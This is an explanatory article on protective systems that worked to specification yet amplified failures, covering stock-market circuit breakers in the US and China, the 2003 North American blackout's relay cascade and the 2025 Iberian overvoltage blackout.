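The market-wide breaker did not trigger. The S&P 500 index uses the latest price from each share's home exchange, so for shares that had not yet opened in New York it used Friday's close. The official index fell by only 5.2 per cent at its lowest, while the SPY fund's holdings, valued at current prices, were down 8 per cent. An up-to-date index would have crossed the 7 per cent threshold for a 15-minute halt. The index and the breaker both met their specifications, but the breaker was specified to rely on an index that is least accurate when shares open late. A halt might not have helped much, because SPY began to recover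 within minutes.

Arca conceded that its limits had been "too narrow" and proposed wider ones in the SEC's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; NYSE Arca, Inc.; Notice of Filing of Proposed Rule Change* (2015). The exchanges then agreed on a common method, which the Federal Register's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; NYSE Arca, Inc.; Notice of Filing of Proposed Rule Change* (2016) sets out. A fund that halts at the bottom of its band can reopen at any price up to the top of the band, so the fund in the example could go from $75 to about $83. If the auction can't match the orders, the halt lasts another five minutes and the permitted range widens by 5 per cent in the direction of the buying or selling pressure. This repeats until the auction succeeds.

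Previously, other exchanges could resume trading after ten minutes even if the home exchange had not reopened. The Federal Register's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Approving the Twelfth Amendment* (2017) requires them to wait for the home exchange to reopen, unless it has a technical fault.

### China, January 2016

China's circuit breaker first operated on Monday 4 January 2016. It followed the CSI 300, an index of large companies listed in Shanghai and Shenzhen. A move of 5 per cent halted trading for 15 minutes, and a move of 7 per cent closed the market for the day. The index fell through both thresholds on the first day and again on Thursday 7 January, when the market closed within half an hour of opening. On both days the index reached 7 per cent only minutes after the first halt. The regulator suspended the breaker on the evening of 7 January.

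Many observers blamed the magnet effect, in which traders sell early because they expect a halt. Suppose a fund has to raise cash by the end of the day. Selling at once instead of gradually lowers the price it gets by 0.5 per cent. If the market closes before it has sold, it must borrow the money at a cost of 3 per cent of the sale. Selling at once is worthwhile if the chance of an early close is above one in six (0.5 divided by 3).

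With the index down 3 per cent, the fund puts the chance of an early close at 10 per cent and waits. At 4 per cent down, it puts the chance at 25 per cent and sells. Its sale pushes the index down to 4.3 per cent, and the chance of an early close rises to 35 per cent. A second fund, for which an early close would cost only 1.5 per cent, had been waiting because its break-even point is one in three. It now sells too. Neither fund would have hurried into this positive feedback without the breaker.

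*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) derives the effect from a mathematical model of a market in which investors trade to share risk. It compares the market with and without a breaker. With a breaker, volatility rises sharply and trading increases as prices approach the threshold, which makes a halt more likely. An earlier version by Chen, Petukhov and Wang (2017) also found that a breaker tends to lower share prices. The 2024 paper's empirical analysis supports the model's predictions.

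*Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* concludes that the two days of halts in China failed to stabilise the market, delayed price adjustment and contributed to volatility. *The magnet effect of circuit breakers and its interactions with price limits* (2020) examines a few shares that rose to their daily price ceiling while the rest of the market collapsed. By one measure, the pull of the ceiling grew six-fold as the index came within 3 per cent of the breaker's threshold. This suggests that traders hurried to trade when they expected a halt, although the sample was small and these traders were rushing to buy rather than sell.

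But investors had other reasons to sell that week, including weak factory figures, a falling currency and the approaching end of a ban on share sales by large shareholders. The breaker may explain the rush towards 7 per cent on the two days, but it can't explain all of the market's fall in January 2016. Shanghai's main index lost more than a fifth of its value that month, and about half of that loss came after the regulator had suspended the breaker.

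Research on daily price limits for single shares is also divided. *Statistical Properties and Pre-hit Dynamics of Price Limit Hits* (2015) reports no consensus, citing a Korean study that found a magnet effect and a study of American bond futures that found that prices tended to reverse near the limit. *The cooling-off effect of price limits in the Chinese stock markets* (2018) argues that limits calm trading.

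The disagreement arises partly because a price falling quickly towards a threshold might have kept falling anyway. The SEC's *Cornerstone Analysis of the Impact of Straddle States on Options Market Quality* (2016) ran into this problem when it studied share options around limit up-limit down events. Trading conditions worsened before an event, but they were about as bad when a price only came close to its limit. Traders may have been anticipating a halt or reacting to the price move itself.

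### The four American halts of March 2020

The US market-wide circuit breaker had its main test at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, when the S&P 500 fell by 7 per cent during the day four times in eight trading days. Each fall triggered a 15-minute trading halt. The exchanges' working group lists the times of the halts.

| Date in March 2020 | Start of halt (New York time) | S&P 500 at the close |
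|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34:13 a.m. | down 7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35:44 a.m. | down 9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30:01 a.m. | down 12% |
| 18 March | 12:56:17 p.m. | down 5.2% |

The index never reached the second threshold of 13 per cent, whereas China's index reached its second threshold within minutes on both days. The working group concluded that the halts had calmed the market without causing harm. Prices became less volatile after each reopening, and on most of the days more individual shares then halted for rising too fast than for falling too fast. However, the group consisted of the exchanges and their industry advisers, who were judging their own rules. Three of the halts also came within six minutes of the opening, and trading usually calms after the first 15 minutes anyway.

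A later study by the exchanges' trade association reached a similar conclusion, finding that share returns stabilised on average and that there was no magnet effect, according to Markets Media's *Circuit Breakers Effective for Managing Volatility* (2022). *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* compares changes in trading around the halts with changes in a control group. Volatility and trading costs rose immediately after the market reopened, but so did trading volume, and people bought more of the shares that had fallen furthest. The paper concludes that the halts helped to stabilise the market, which seems fair if the aim is to bring buyers back.

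These findings are hard to reconcile with those of Chen and colleagues, and four halts in one crisis are too few to show which are right. The better-supported conclusion is that American halts did little harm in March 2020. It is not known whether the market would have fallen further without them.

### When a halt damps a fall and when it feeds one

A halt helps most when prices are falling because buyers have not had time to respond. The clearest example is the five-second pause in E-mini trading during the Flash Crash, when buyers could still see other prices and needed only a moment to enter orders. A halt helps much less if it takes away information buyers need. Since October 2020, exchanges have reopened the main stock-index futures five minutes before shares after a 15-minute market-wide halt, so that buyers have a price to work from.

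The length of a halt also matters. In the example of the two funds, a 15-minute halt would do them little harm, so they would have little reason to sell early. They hurry because the market might close for the day. In China that could happen if prices fell just two more percentage points after the first halt, compared with 13 more in the United States. This would explain why the magnet effect seems stronger in China, though the two markets also differ in other ways, including the large share of trading by individuals in China.

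Traders can rush to trade before a halt only if they can predict it. *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers* therefore proposes a breaker that responds to volatility instead of a fixed price level, and finds in a mathematical model that this weakens the magnet effect. Such a breaker would still need a sound way to restart trading, because the reopening rules caused most of the damage that breakers did on 24 August.

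## The North American blackout of August 2003

On the afternoon of 14 August 2003, about 50 million people in eight American states and the Canadian province of Ontario lost power. Some parts of the United States had no power for four days, and estimates of the American cost range from $4 billion to $10 billion. The main account is the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004), which the two governments commissioned the day after the blackout. It traces the start to overgrown trees and stalled alarm software in Ohio, and much of the spread to protective relays that operated as they were set to.

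### How a grid stays in balance

In 2003 nobody could store large amounts of electricity economically, so power stations had to generate it at the moment customers used it. The balance between supply and demand affects the frequency of the alternating current, which in North America should be 60 cycles per second. If customers draw more power than the generators supply, the generators slow down and the frequency falls, and if they draw less, it rises. Large deviations can damage turbine blades, so when the frequency drops too far, automatic equipment cuts off blocks of customers to save the rest of the system, which engineers call load shedding.

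Operators have little control over the route power takes. It divides among all the available lines, and more of it flows where the impedance (a line's opposition to alternating current) is lower. When one line disconnects, its share moves to the others at once. A heavily loaded line heats up, stretches and sags, and if it comes too close to a tree, current jumps to the ground, which is called a short circuit, or fault. Operators are supposed to run the grid so that it can survive the loss of any single line or generator, and to restore that ability within 30 minutes of losing one.

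### What a protective relay measures

A protective relay on a transmission line measures the voltage and current at one end. If the readings look like a fault, the relay signals a circuit breaker, a large switch, to disconnect the line. The power that line was carrying immediately shifts to neighbouring lines.

The most common type, the impedance relay, divides voltage by current to get the line's apparent impedance:

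Z = V / I

During a short circuit, the wire between the relay and the fault is almost the only thing limiting the current. Each mile of wire has about the same impedance, so the ratio of voltage to current indicates how far away the fault is. If a line has 0.6 ohms of impedance per mile, a reading of 30 ohms puts the fault 50 miles away.

Each relay has three zones. Zone 1 covers the nearest 80 per cent of the line and trips without delay. Zone 2 covers the whole line and a little beyond it, and trips after a slight delay. Zone 3 reaches well past the far end and serves as a backup. If a fault occurs on a neighbouring line and the breaker there jams, the fault keeps drawing current until something else cuts it off. A zone 3 relay waits a second or two for the nearer equipment to act, then trips its own line. EZ-pdh's *Systems Failure Anatomy of a Blackout*, which reproduces a technical analysis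 by the industry's reliability body, reports that at 15:59 on the day of the blackout, for example, a breaker at the West Akron substation in Ohio was slow to open, and backup equipment had to disconnect the five remaining lines there.

A zone 3 relay can trip a healthy line because a low ratio of voltage to current does not always mean a fault. On a three-phase line, this ratio, the apparent impedance, equals the square of the voltage between two of the wires divided by the total power. For example, if a line operates at its full voltage of 345 kilovolts (kV) and carries 1,000 megavolt-amperes (MVA, a measure of total power flow), the relay measures 345² / 1,000, or about 119 ohms. If other lines then trip, so that this one carries 2,000 MVA and its voltage drops to 90 per cent, or 310.5 kV, the relay measures 310.5² / 2,000, or about 48 ohms. A relay set to reach 50 ohms will treat that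 as a distant fault and trip the line.

Real relays also account for how far the current lags behind the voltage, measured as an angle. This lag is large during a fault, so engineers give the relay its longest reach at that angle and a shorter one at the smaller angles of ordinary loads. But the lag also grows when a line carries a lot of reactive power, the part of the flow that supports voltage and does no useful work. An overloaded line with a heavy reactive flow therefore resembles a fault more closely than one would expect from the simple ratio.

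Engineers knew about this problem before 2003. The Task Force notes that many regions of the United States and Canada had stopped using zone 3 relays on lines of 230 kV and above because the relays could trip on a heavy load.

### Failed alarms and overgrown trees

The events that led to the blackout began around Cleveland and Akron, an area served by the utility FirstEnergy. A large generating unit there, Eastlake 5, shut down at 13:31, so FirstEnergy had to import more power over its transmission lines. Shortly after 14:14, the alarm program in its control room stalled. FirstEnergy had no separate warning that the alarm system had failed, and its operators took the lack of alarms to mean that all was well.

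At 14:41 the main computer running the alarm program failed. Its software moved automatically to a backup computer with the alarm program still stalled, and the backup failed 13 minutes later. Technical staff had restarted the main computer by 15:08 without asking the operators whether the alarms worked. They did not learn that the alarms had stopped until 15:42, when an operator told them.

Meanwhile, three 345 kV lines touched trees and tripped. A fourth, Sammis–Star, tripped without touching anything.

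| Line | Final trip | Load as a share of emergency rating | What set off the relay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harding–Chamberlin | 15:05:41 | 44% | Tree contact |
| Hanna–Juniper | 15:32:03 | 88% | Tree contact |
| Star–South Canton | 15:41:35 | 93% | Tree contact |
| Sammis–Star | 16:05:57 | 130% | Heavy load and low voltage |

The first three lines were within their limits, so they should not have sagged into anything. They hit trees that FirstEnergy had let grow into the space it was supposed to keep clear. The relays on these lines detected real short circuits and correctly disconnected them.

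At 14:32, American Electric Power (AEP), a neighbouring utility, called FirstEnergy's control room about an earlier, brief trip of the Star–South Canton line. FirstEnergy's operators had received no alarm and dismissed the report. An operator at the Perry nuclear plant called three times about unstable voltage, and warned on the third call that "you're going to have a bigger problem".

The regional coordinator, the Midwest Independent System Operator (MISO), should have provided a second check on the grid. It had a program that estimated the grid's condition and another that used the estimate to test what would happen if a further line failed. While correcting a data problem, an analyst turned off the timer that ran the first program every five minutes, forgot to turn it back on and went to lunch. A missing update about another line then prevented the first program from reaching a solution.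 Both tools were effectively out of service from 12:15 to 16:04.

As the 345 kV lines failed, their power moved to the smaller 138 kV lines. Sixteen of these eventually failed, the first at 15:39. The Dale–West Canton line carried 160 to 180 per cent of its normal rating for about 20 minutes before it sagged into a tree at 16:05:55. Much of its load moved to Sammis–Star, the last 345 kV route from south-eastern Ohio to the north of the state.

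### The Sammis–Star trip and the thirteen that followed

Two seconds later, at 16:05:57, a zone 3 relay tripped Sammis–Star, although there was no fault on the system. The line was carrying 2,850 amperes, which at full voltage would give an apparent impedance of about 70 ohms. The voltage was well below normal, so the actual reading was lower. The reactive flow was almost ten times its level earlier in the day, which made the load look even more like a fault.

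The relay had such a long reach because its owner wanted it to detect faults on the far side of a transformer at the Star substation in case a breaker there failed. EZ-pdh adds that the line's rating reflected the limits of substation equipment instead of the temperature at which the wires would sag too low. Although Sammis–Star was overloaded, its wires were not about to sag into a tree.

Between 16:06:01 and 16:10:38.6, similar relays tripped another thirteen important lines in Ohio and Michigan. Several of these were zone 2 relays in Michigan that their owners had set to work like zone 3 relays, reaching far beyond the lines they protected and without the usual delay. One of the thirteen lines, Galion–Ohio Central–Muskingum, also had a real fault, so the relay settings can't fully explain its loss.

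The trips formed a cascade with positive feedback. Each one pushed more current onto the remaining lines and lowered the voltage in the area. Both changes reduced the apparent impedance that the other relays measured, bringing them closer to tripping. Each relay had measurements only from its own line, so it could not account for this feedback. Its settings did not distinguish a distant fault from the effects of another relay's trip.

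For about three minutes after the loss of Sammis–Star, the grid stabilized after each line trip. At 16:09:06, the East Lima–Fostoria Central line tripped and cut the main power route into Cleveland and Toledo from the south and west. The flow from Michigan into northern Ohio jumped from 200 to 2,300 megawatts. Lines across Michigan began to trip at 16:10:36, and at 16:10:38.6 a zone 3 relay disconnected the last 345 kV line between northern Ohio and Pennsylvania.

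Detroit, Toledo and Cleveland could now draw outside power only through Ontario. A surge ran anticlockwise around Lake Erie, from Pennsylvania through New York and Ontario into Michigan, and peaked at 3,700 MW at the Canadian border. Within about a second the flow had reversed to 2,100 MW in the other direction, too fast for human operators to intervene.

By 16:10:45 more relays had separated the Northeast from the rest of the eastern grid. The region had been importing power, so it now had too little generation and soon broke into smaller islands. In most of New England and parts of western New York, supply balanced demand and the power stayed on, but many other areas lost power. By 16:13 more than 508 generating units at 265 power plants had shut down.

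### Protection that worked against other protection

The final collapse involved other automatic devices whose owners had chosen their settings separately. Load shedding cut off more than 10,000 MW of demand in New York and 7,800 MW in Ontario to match demand to supply. But many generators had relays set to disconnect them when voltage or frequency strayed too far from normal. When these relays acted too early, they removed supply that the load shedding was meant to preserve.

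Some of the generator settings were needlessly cautious. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force found relays set to disconnect generators when voltage fell to 90 per cent or higher, although it saw no reason for a threshold above 80 per cent. It could not establish how common such problems were, because it received no useful information about the cause for 40 per cent of the generators that went offline.

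In New Brunswick, an automatic scheme disconnected 380 MW of generation. It was designed to respond if the province's main link to New England failed, but the power surge triggered it even though the link stayed intact.

Simply removing the relays would have been dangerous, because they also helped to contain the blackout. Long lines between Pennsylvania and New York tripped early in the surge and separated the failing region from areas that could still balance supply and demand. Protective equipment also disconnected generators before the swings could wreck them, which left most of them in good condition for restarting the system.

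### Which parts failed and which worked as set

The alarm program failed when it stopped producing alarms, and the slow breaker at West Akron also failed. FirstEnergy did not maintain the space around its lines, its operators did not understand the condition of their system, and its technical staff did not check their repair. MISO's monitoring tools were not running when they were needed. The blackout was therefore an interaction accident that included component failures.

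The zone 3 relays fit the definition of operating as designed much better. The Task Force reports that all the relays involved in the fourteen trips "operated according to their settings". The Sammis–Star relay would therefore pass a bench test. The specification gap was in the relay's reach, which was suitable for a distant fault with a jammed breaker but not for a healthy line carrying load shifted from neighbouring lines.

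Today's grid statistics use a broader definition of failure. In its *2024 Misoperation Performance and Improvement Opportunities*, ReliabilityFirst, one of the regional bodies that oversee the American grid, counts a relay's unnecessary operation as a misoperation, whether or not there is a fault. By that definition, the Sammis–Star trip could well count as a misoperation even though the relay followed its settings. This helps identify bad settings, but it also means that misoperation figures mix broken equipment with equipment that worked as specified.

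### Whether the relays caused the blackout

According to the Task Force, if the zone 2 and zone 3 relays had not tripped so quickly, the overloaded lines would have kept heating, and each might have lasted as long as 20 to 30 minutes before it sagged into something. The Task Force thought this period of stable but worsening conditions could have lasted 15 minutes to an hour. Operators might then have recognised the danger and cut off some customers in Ohio to save the rest. The Task Force concluded that the relays "did not cause the blackout" but that they certainly expanded and accelerated it.

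The estimate is reasonable but partly guesswork. The Dale–West Canton line stayed in service for 20 minutes under severe overload, so a line can last that long. But wind, temperature and ground clearance vary, and the Task Force acknowledged that even sophisticated modelling could not predict the delay.

It is also unclear whether anyone would have used the extra time. FirstEnergy's shift supervisor told his manager at about 15:45 that they seemed to be losing the system, yet the company never declared an emergency or tried to cut off customers. But AEP's operators already knew that the situation was serious, and MISO's tools had started working again two minutes before Sammis–Star tripped. An hour might have been enough for these people to agree on what to do, but 15 minutes probably would not have been.

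Automatic load shedding would have been a more dependable remedy. The Task Force calculated that cutting 1,500 MW of demand around Cleveland and Akron before the Sammis–Star line tripped could have averted the blackout. Equipment that sheds load when voltage falls could have done this without waiting for an operator to understand the problem, but FirstEnergy had not installed any in the area.

The North American Electric Reliability Council (NERC), the industry body that wrote the grid's operating standards, also declined to call the relays a cause. NERC's *August 14, 2003, Blackout* uses that word only for conditions that were each necessary for the blackout and together sufficient. It includes only conditions that existed before the loss of Sammis–Star, because the installed controls could hardly have stopped the cascade afterwards. The causes it lists are FirstEnergy's lack of awareness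 of conditions on its system, overgrown trees near its lines, and poor support from the regional coordinators. It lists the effects of zone 3 relays separately, among other deficiencies.

This division makes sense for deciding who should have prevented the emergency in Ohio, but it explains less well why people in New York and Toronto lost power. The relay settings were in place long before 14 August, and the Sammis–Star trip that NERC treats as the turning point was itself a zone 3 operation. If the relay had tolerated the overload, the emergency would still have needed a solution, but the cascade might not have started at that moment. The trees and the missed warnings put northern Ohio in danger, and the relay settings were much of the reason the outages spread so far and so fast.

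### Mandatory standards and the new rule for relays

In 2003 NERC's standards were voluntary. NERC found seven violations connected with the blackout but could not impose penalties. The companies it oversaw also funded it, through regional councils. The first of the Task Force's 46 recommendations was to make reliability standards mandatory, with penalties for violations.

Congress passed the necessary law in 2005. NERC became the official reliability organisation in July 2006, and compliance with its standards became mandatory from June 2007, according to Bhatt and Myrda's *10th Anniversary of Great Northeast Blackout*. NERC now develops the standards, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) must approve them before they take effect in the United States.

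Work on the relays had begun sooner, in February 2004, when NERC told the owners of transmission lines to check the zone 3 relays on all lines of 230 kV and above. The Task Force wanted the review to include important lines at 115 and 138 kV, as well as zone 2 relays set to behave like zone 3. This was sensible, since both had been involved in the cascade. In its *Protection System Review Program* (2006), NERC agreed that a review limited to zone 3 was too narrow, because other relays could also trip under heavy load.

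Shortening a relay's reach makes it more tolerant of overloads, but the relay may then miss some distant faults, and a line that stays connected during an overload may suffer wear. NERC's *Protection System Review Program* (2005) told utilities to accept some loss of equipment life in rare, extreme emergencies, and recognised that they would have to make some relays less sensitive or replace them.

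The permanent rule, NERC's *Standard PRC-023-1* (2008), covers relay loadability, which is the load a line can carry before its relay trips. It requires owners to choose relay settings that do not limit the grid's ability to carry power but still protect it from all faults. The first of thirteen ways to comply is to set the relay so it does not trip at or below 150 per cent of the line's highest seasonal rating, assuming the voltage has fallen to 85 per cent of normal and the current lags by 30 degrees.

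Sammis–Star had an emergency rating of 2,193 amperes, so the rule would require its relay to tolerate about 3,290 amperes. At 85 per cent voltage, that corresponds to an apparent impedance of about 51 ohms. The current on 14 August was 130 per cent of the rating, which even at 85 per cent voltage would have given a reading of about 59 ohms. By this measure the line would have stayed in service. That is less certain given the heavy reactive flow, because the current may have lagged by more than the 30 degrees in the test, and a relay reaches further at larger angles.

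FERC's *Transmission Relay Loadability Reliability Standard* proposed to make the standard legally binding by approving it under section 215, which Congress had added to the Federal Power Act in 2005. FERC's *Relay Performance During Stable Power Swings Reliability Standard* dates the approval to 18 March 2010, more than six and a half years after the blackout. FERC also ordered NERC to write a further standard for relays that might trip during power swings from which the grid would have recovered.

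### The record since the reforms

NERC's *2025 State of Reliability* (2025) reports that transmission outages on the American grid are becoming shorter and less severe and that service returns more quickly. These trends are consistent with the reforms having worked, but they cover the whole transmission system. Tree trimming and operator training have also changed and monitoring has improved, so the trends can't show how much the relay standard contributed. Blackouts on the scale of 2003 are so rare that even a long period without one would be weak evidence of its effect.

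Relays and related equipment still contribute to many disturbances. Misoperations played a part in 34 of the 60 transmission-related events that NERC recorded in 2024, down from 46 of 70 in 2023, according to RTO Insider's *IESO Reliability Compliance Plan Focuses on CIP, Modeling, IBRs*. They are nonetheless a small share of all protection operations. WECC's *Indicator Dashboard Report Q4 2025* puts them at 4.3 per cent in the western grid in the last quarter of 2025. These figures do not separate trips on heavy load, the problem the standard was written to solve, from other kinds of error.

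NERC's *North American bulk power system performed reliably in 2025* (2026) reports further measurable improvements but warns that growing demand and changes in the equipment connected to the grid are reducing the margin for error.

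## The Iberian blackout of April 2025

At 12:33 p.m. on 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost all power in less than 90 seconds. The blackout affected more than 50 million people and lasted up to 12 hours in Portugal and up to 16 in parts of Spain. Power plants in Spain disconnected because the voltage was too high, and no earlier European blackout had developed that way. In Ohio in 2003, by contrast, relays had tripped lines because of heavy loads and low voltage.

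The main account is the *Expert Panel Final Report*, which ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission operators, released on 20 March 2026. Experts from Austria and Hungary led the 49-member panel. Its members also included people from the Spanish grid operator, Red Eléctrica, and the Spanish regulator, according to ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout*. The panel's task was to explain the blackout, and it did not assign legal responsibility.

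### Voltage and reactive power

Voltage is the electrical pressure that drives current through a wire. Spain's main grid operates at about 400 kilovolts (kV). Excessive voltage can damage equipment, so power plants have overvoltage relays. Each relay measures the voltage at a single point and disconnects the plant if the reading rises above a set threshold, immediately or after a short delay.

Alternating current reverses direction many times a second. In every cycle, motors, transformers and power lines store a little energy and return it. This back-and-forth flow is called reactive power and is measured in megavolt-amperes reactive (MVAr). By convention, a motor absorbs reactive power, which lowers the voltage nearby, and a capacitor produces it, which raises the voltage.

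A power line produces a nearly constant amount of reactive power whenever it is switched on, and it absorbs an amount that grows with the square of the current. Suppose a busy line produces and absorbs 60 MVAr. At half the current it absorbs only 15 MVAr, so it adds 45 MVAr to the grid and pushes the voltage up. Bialek (2026) notes in *Iberian blackout* that voltages therefore tend to rise at night, when lines carry little current.

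Operators can hold voltage down in several ways. Conventional power stations have large spinning generators that automatically adjust their reactive power within a fraction of a second. Shunt reactors are coils that absorb reactive power once someone connects them. Some transformers can change their ratio in small steps, but they typically wait 30 to 120 seconds before each step to avoid reacting to brief disturbances. The inverters that connect wind and solar plants to the grid can also control voltage quickly, but Spanish rules had them operate differently.

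### How one disconnection leads to the next

Spain required wind and solar plants to run at a fixed power factor, which keeps a plant's reactive power in a constant ratio to its output. If P is the output in megawatts and pf is the power factor, the reactive power Q is:

Q = P × tan(arccos(pf))

At a power factor of 0.98, a plant absorbs about 20 MVAr for every 100 MW it generates. If its output drops from 500 MW to 250 MW, its absorption drops from about 100 MVAr to 50 MVAr and the voltage rises. The rule does not depend on voltage, so the plant responds the same way even if the voltage is already too high. If the plant trips, it stops absorbing reactive power immediately.

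Whether the next plant also trips depends on how close its relay already is to its threshold. Albustami and Taha (2025), in *The Iberian Blackout*, derive a measure of this risk, which in simplified form is:

K = S × Q / h

Here Q is the absorption lost in the first trip, S is the rise in voltage at the second plant's relay for each MVAr lost, and h is how far that relay's present reading is below its threshold. If K is 1 or more, the voltage at the relay reaches the threshold.

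Suppose three solar plants each absorb 80 MVAr, and every MVAr lost raises the voltage at the other plants by 0.015 kV. When plant A trips, the voltage rises by 1.2 kV. Plant B was 1 kV below its threshold, so it trips and adds another 1.2 kV. Plant C was 2 kV below its threshold and would have stayed connected if only A had tripped, but the combined rise of 2.4 kV trips it as well. This is a cascade with positive feedback, and every relay in it may be operating as set.

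### The oscillations and the operators' response

On the morning of 28 April, wind and solar plants supplied about 70 per cent of Spain's generation, and the country was exporting about 5 GW. Twice in half an hour, power flows on the grid began to swing back and forth. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* describes the first oscillation, from 12:03 to 12:08, as a swing of 0.63 cycles per second that mainly affected Iberia. The panel traced it to inverter-based equipment in southern Spain. In the second, from 12:19 to 12:22, generators in Iberia swung against those in eastern Europe about once every five seconds, a pattern grid engineers already knew well.

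Spanish and French operators followed a joint protocol for calming such oscillations. They reduced exports from Spain to France, reconnected transmission lines within Spain (ten 400 kV lines, by Bialek's count) and switched a direct-current link between the two countries to a fixed power flow. The voltage dipped during the oscillations, so operators also disconnected some shunt reactors.

These measures worked, but they left the grid more prone to high voltage. Less power now flowed, and it was spread over more lines, so the lines absorbed less reactive power. The reactors that operators had switched off absorbed none. At 12:32 the voltage on the main grid was still below 420 kV and within its limits, so operators making the usual check on transmission voltages would not have seen how little margin some plants had left.

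### The last 90 seconds

From 12:32:00 to 12:32:48, large renewable plants reduced their output by about 500 MW. Albustami and Taha calculate that this removed about 100 MVAr of reactive power absorption. Some of these plants had no limit on how fast they could change output, and ENTSO-E compares the effect of the fastest changes to switching equipment on or off. Smaller wind and solar units cut another 208 MW for unknown reasons. Net demand on local networks rose by about 317 MW, partly because rooftop solar systems disconnected because of high voltage.

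The large disconnections began less than ten seconds later.

| Time | Event | Generation lost |
|---|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada trips, cutting off wind and solar plants | 355 MW |
| 12:33:16 | Solar plants near Badajoz disconnect | 727 MW |
| 12:33:17 to 12:33:18 | Wind and solar plants in five provinces disconnect | 928 MW |
| 12:33:19 | Iberia starts to fall out of step with the rest of Europe | |
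| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France trip | |
| 12:33:24 | The direct-current link to France disconnects | |

The grid lost more than 2.5 GW of generation within about 78 seconds. No plants in Portugal disconnected until 12:33:18, so the cascade had developed in Spain before it blacked out both countries.

The Granada transformer had been absorbing 165 MVAr when it tripped. The voltage on its 400 kV side was 417.9 kV, within the range of 380 to 420 kV that most of Europe uses, but that reading doesn't show whether the relay had a faulty setting. Modern Power Systems reports that the relay was on the 220 kV side, where the voltage depends on the transformer's ratio. If the ratio had been set so that 390 kV on the 400 kV side gave 230 kV on the 220 kV side, then 418 kV would have given about 246 kV, enough to trip a relay set at 245 kV. The transformer could not have adjusted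 its ratio in time to prevent this.

### Why load shedding could not stop the collapse

The loss of so many plants left Iberia short of power, and the grid's frequency fell. At 12:33:19, automatic load shedding began disconnecting pumps and customers. Power Magazine reports that the panel found the load shedding had worked as designed in both countries.

Cutting demand helps when frequency is low, but it also tends to raise voltage, because motors and other loads stop absorbing reactive power and the lines that served them carry less current. Both effects would have helped in Ohio in 2003, where voltage was low, but in Spain they pushed the voltage closer to the thresholds at which more plants would trip. Some of the disconnected circuits may also have contained rooftop solar panels, in which case disconnecting them removed generation along with demand.

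Load shedding was not to blame for the collapse, however. It started after the largest plant losses, in the same second that Iberia began to lose synchronism with the European grid. Engineers had designed the scheme for a shortage of generation, and its specification had no response to the high voltage that was making plants disconnect. The panel judged it "not sufficiently equipped" for a fast cascade caused by high voltage.

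### Which causes count as operating as designed

The wind and solar plants running at a fixed power factor fit the definition well. They kept the ratio of reactive to active power that the rules required, and a bench test would confirm it. The load shedding equipment also fits, as do the relays that cut the lines to France once the two grids were out of step. The rooftop systems probably fit too. The panel wants new requirements for small solar systems to stay connected through brief high voltage, which suggests that the old requirements did not ensure this.

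Some overvoltage relays do not fit the category of systems operating as designed. The panel found that certain plants had thresholds below the levels the rules allow, and that some disconnected instantly instead of waiting for a brief spike to pass. These relays may have followed their settings, but a plant that disconnects earlier than its grid requirements allow does not meet its specification. ENTSO-E's summary groups these settings with others that were merely "not aligned with system needs", so it isn't possible to tell how many plants broke a rule.

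Conventional power stations are harder to classify. Spain's rules required each large generator to match a reference level of reactive power in at least 9 of the 12 samples taken each hour. On the morning of the blackout, several generators matched it less than 75 per cent of the time. Bialek calls this non-compliance, but Albustami and Taha point out that the panel reported the figures without deciding whether anyone had broken the rules. The rules also didn't specify how quickly a generator had to respond, so a plant could have met its hourly target and still been little use in the last minute before the blackout.

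Spain had also chosen to switch its shunt reactors manually. At 12:32 about 58 per cent of their capacity was connected, and operators did not have time to connect the rest. Spanish rules allowed the voltage on the main grid to reach 435 kV on occasion, but only required plants to stay connected up to 435 or 440 kV, depending on their age. The gap between the highest acceptable voltage and the level above which a plant could disconnect was therefore 5 kV for some plants and zero for others. In Portugal the upper limit for grid voltage was 420 kV.

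The blackout is therefore a mixed case. Equipment that followed its rules drove much of the feedback, but some plants disconnected too early, and Bialek attributes the first oscillation to malfunctioning controls at a solar plant. For some of the early trips, nobody can properly check whether the equipment worked as designed. WattClarity's *Final Report released 'Grid Incident in Spain and Portugal'* (2026) quotes the panel as saying that it could not identify why those units had tripped because the plant owners had no fault recordings to provide.

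### The dispute over blame

The Spanish government's 2025 investigation blamed the blackout on several failures. According to a summary by the think tank Agora Energiewende, it found that too few conventional units were scheduled to control voltage, that several of those running did not respond correctly, and that some conventional plants disconnected before the voltage reached the regulated thresholds.

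Red Eléctrica (2025) maintained that its defence systems had activated as planned but could not contain an incident of this kind. The company again denied wrongdoing after the panel's final report, according to PV Tech's *Combination of voltage and oscillation caused Iberian blackout, says ENTSO-E report*. The large generating companies blame Red Eléctrica. In Bolsamania's *Las grandes eléctricas insisten en culpar a REE del apagón* (2026), the head of their trade association says that the operator ran the grid that day with the year's lowest level of conventional generation, despite earlier warnings about voltage.

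The generators are partly right about scheduling. Gouverneur describes how a power station in Andalusia became unavailable on the evening before the blackout. Red Eléctrica replaced it for the night but decided, after a security assessment, that it did not need a replacement for the rest of the day. Only ten conventional plants were providing fast voltage control, and few of them were in the south, where the large disconnections began. Reactive power has mostly local effects, so a plant in northern Spain could not easily make up for one missing in Andalusia. But extra plants would have helped only if they had absorbed reactive power when the grid needed it, and the panel's figures give reason to doubt that they would have.

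Spain's markets and competition regulator, the CNMC, opened proceedings in April 2026. El Español's *La CNMC ya tiene cuantificadas las primeras sanciones por el apagón* (2026) reports that three cases concern alleged "very serious" infringements, including those against Iberdrola and Redeia, Red Eléctrica's parent company. In early December the CNMC was preparing its first proposed fines, for minor infringements, which carry a maximum fine of €600,000, according to Qué!'s *La CNMC prepara las primeras multas por el apagón* (2026). Legal responsibility remains undecided. Qué!'s *Las multas de la CNMC por el gran apagón eléctrico* (2026) reports that the CNMC expects to close about fifty cases in March 2027 and has left Red Eléctrica's until last.

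### Renewable energy and inertia

The blackout also became part of a political argument about Spain's reliance on renewable energy and its plan to close its nuclear plants. One common theory was that the grid had too little inertia, the energy stored in heavy spinning generators, which slows changes in frequency. Wind and solar plants connected through inverters generally provide much less of it.

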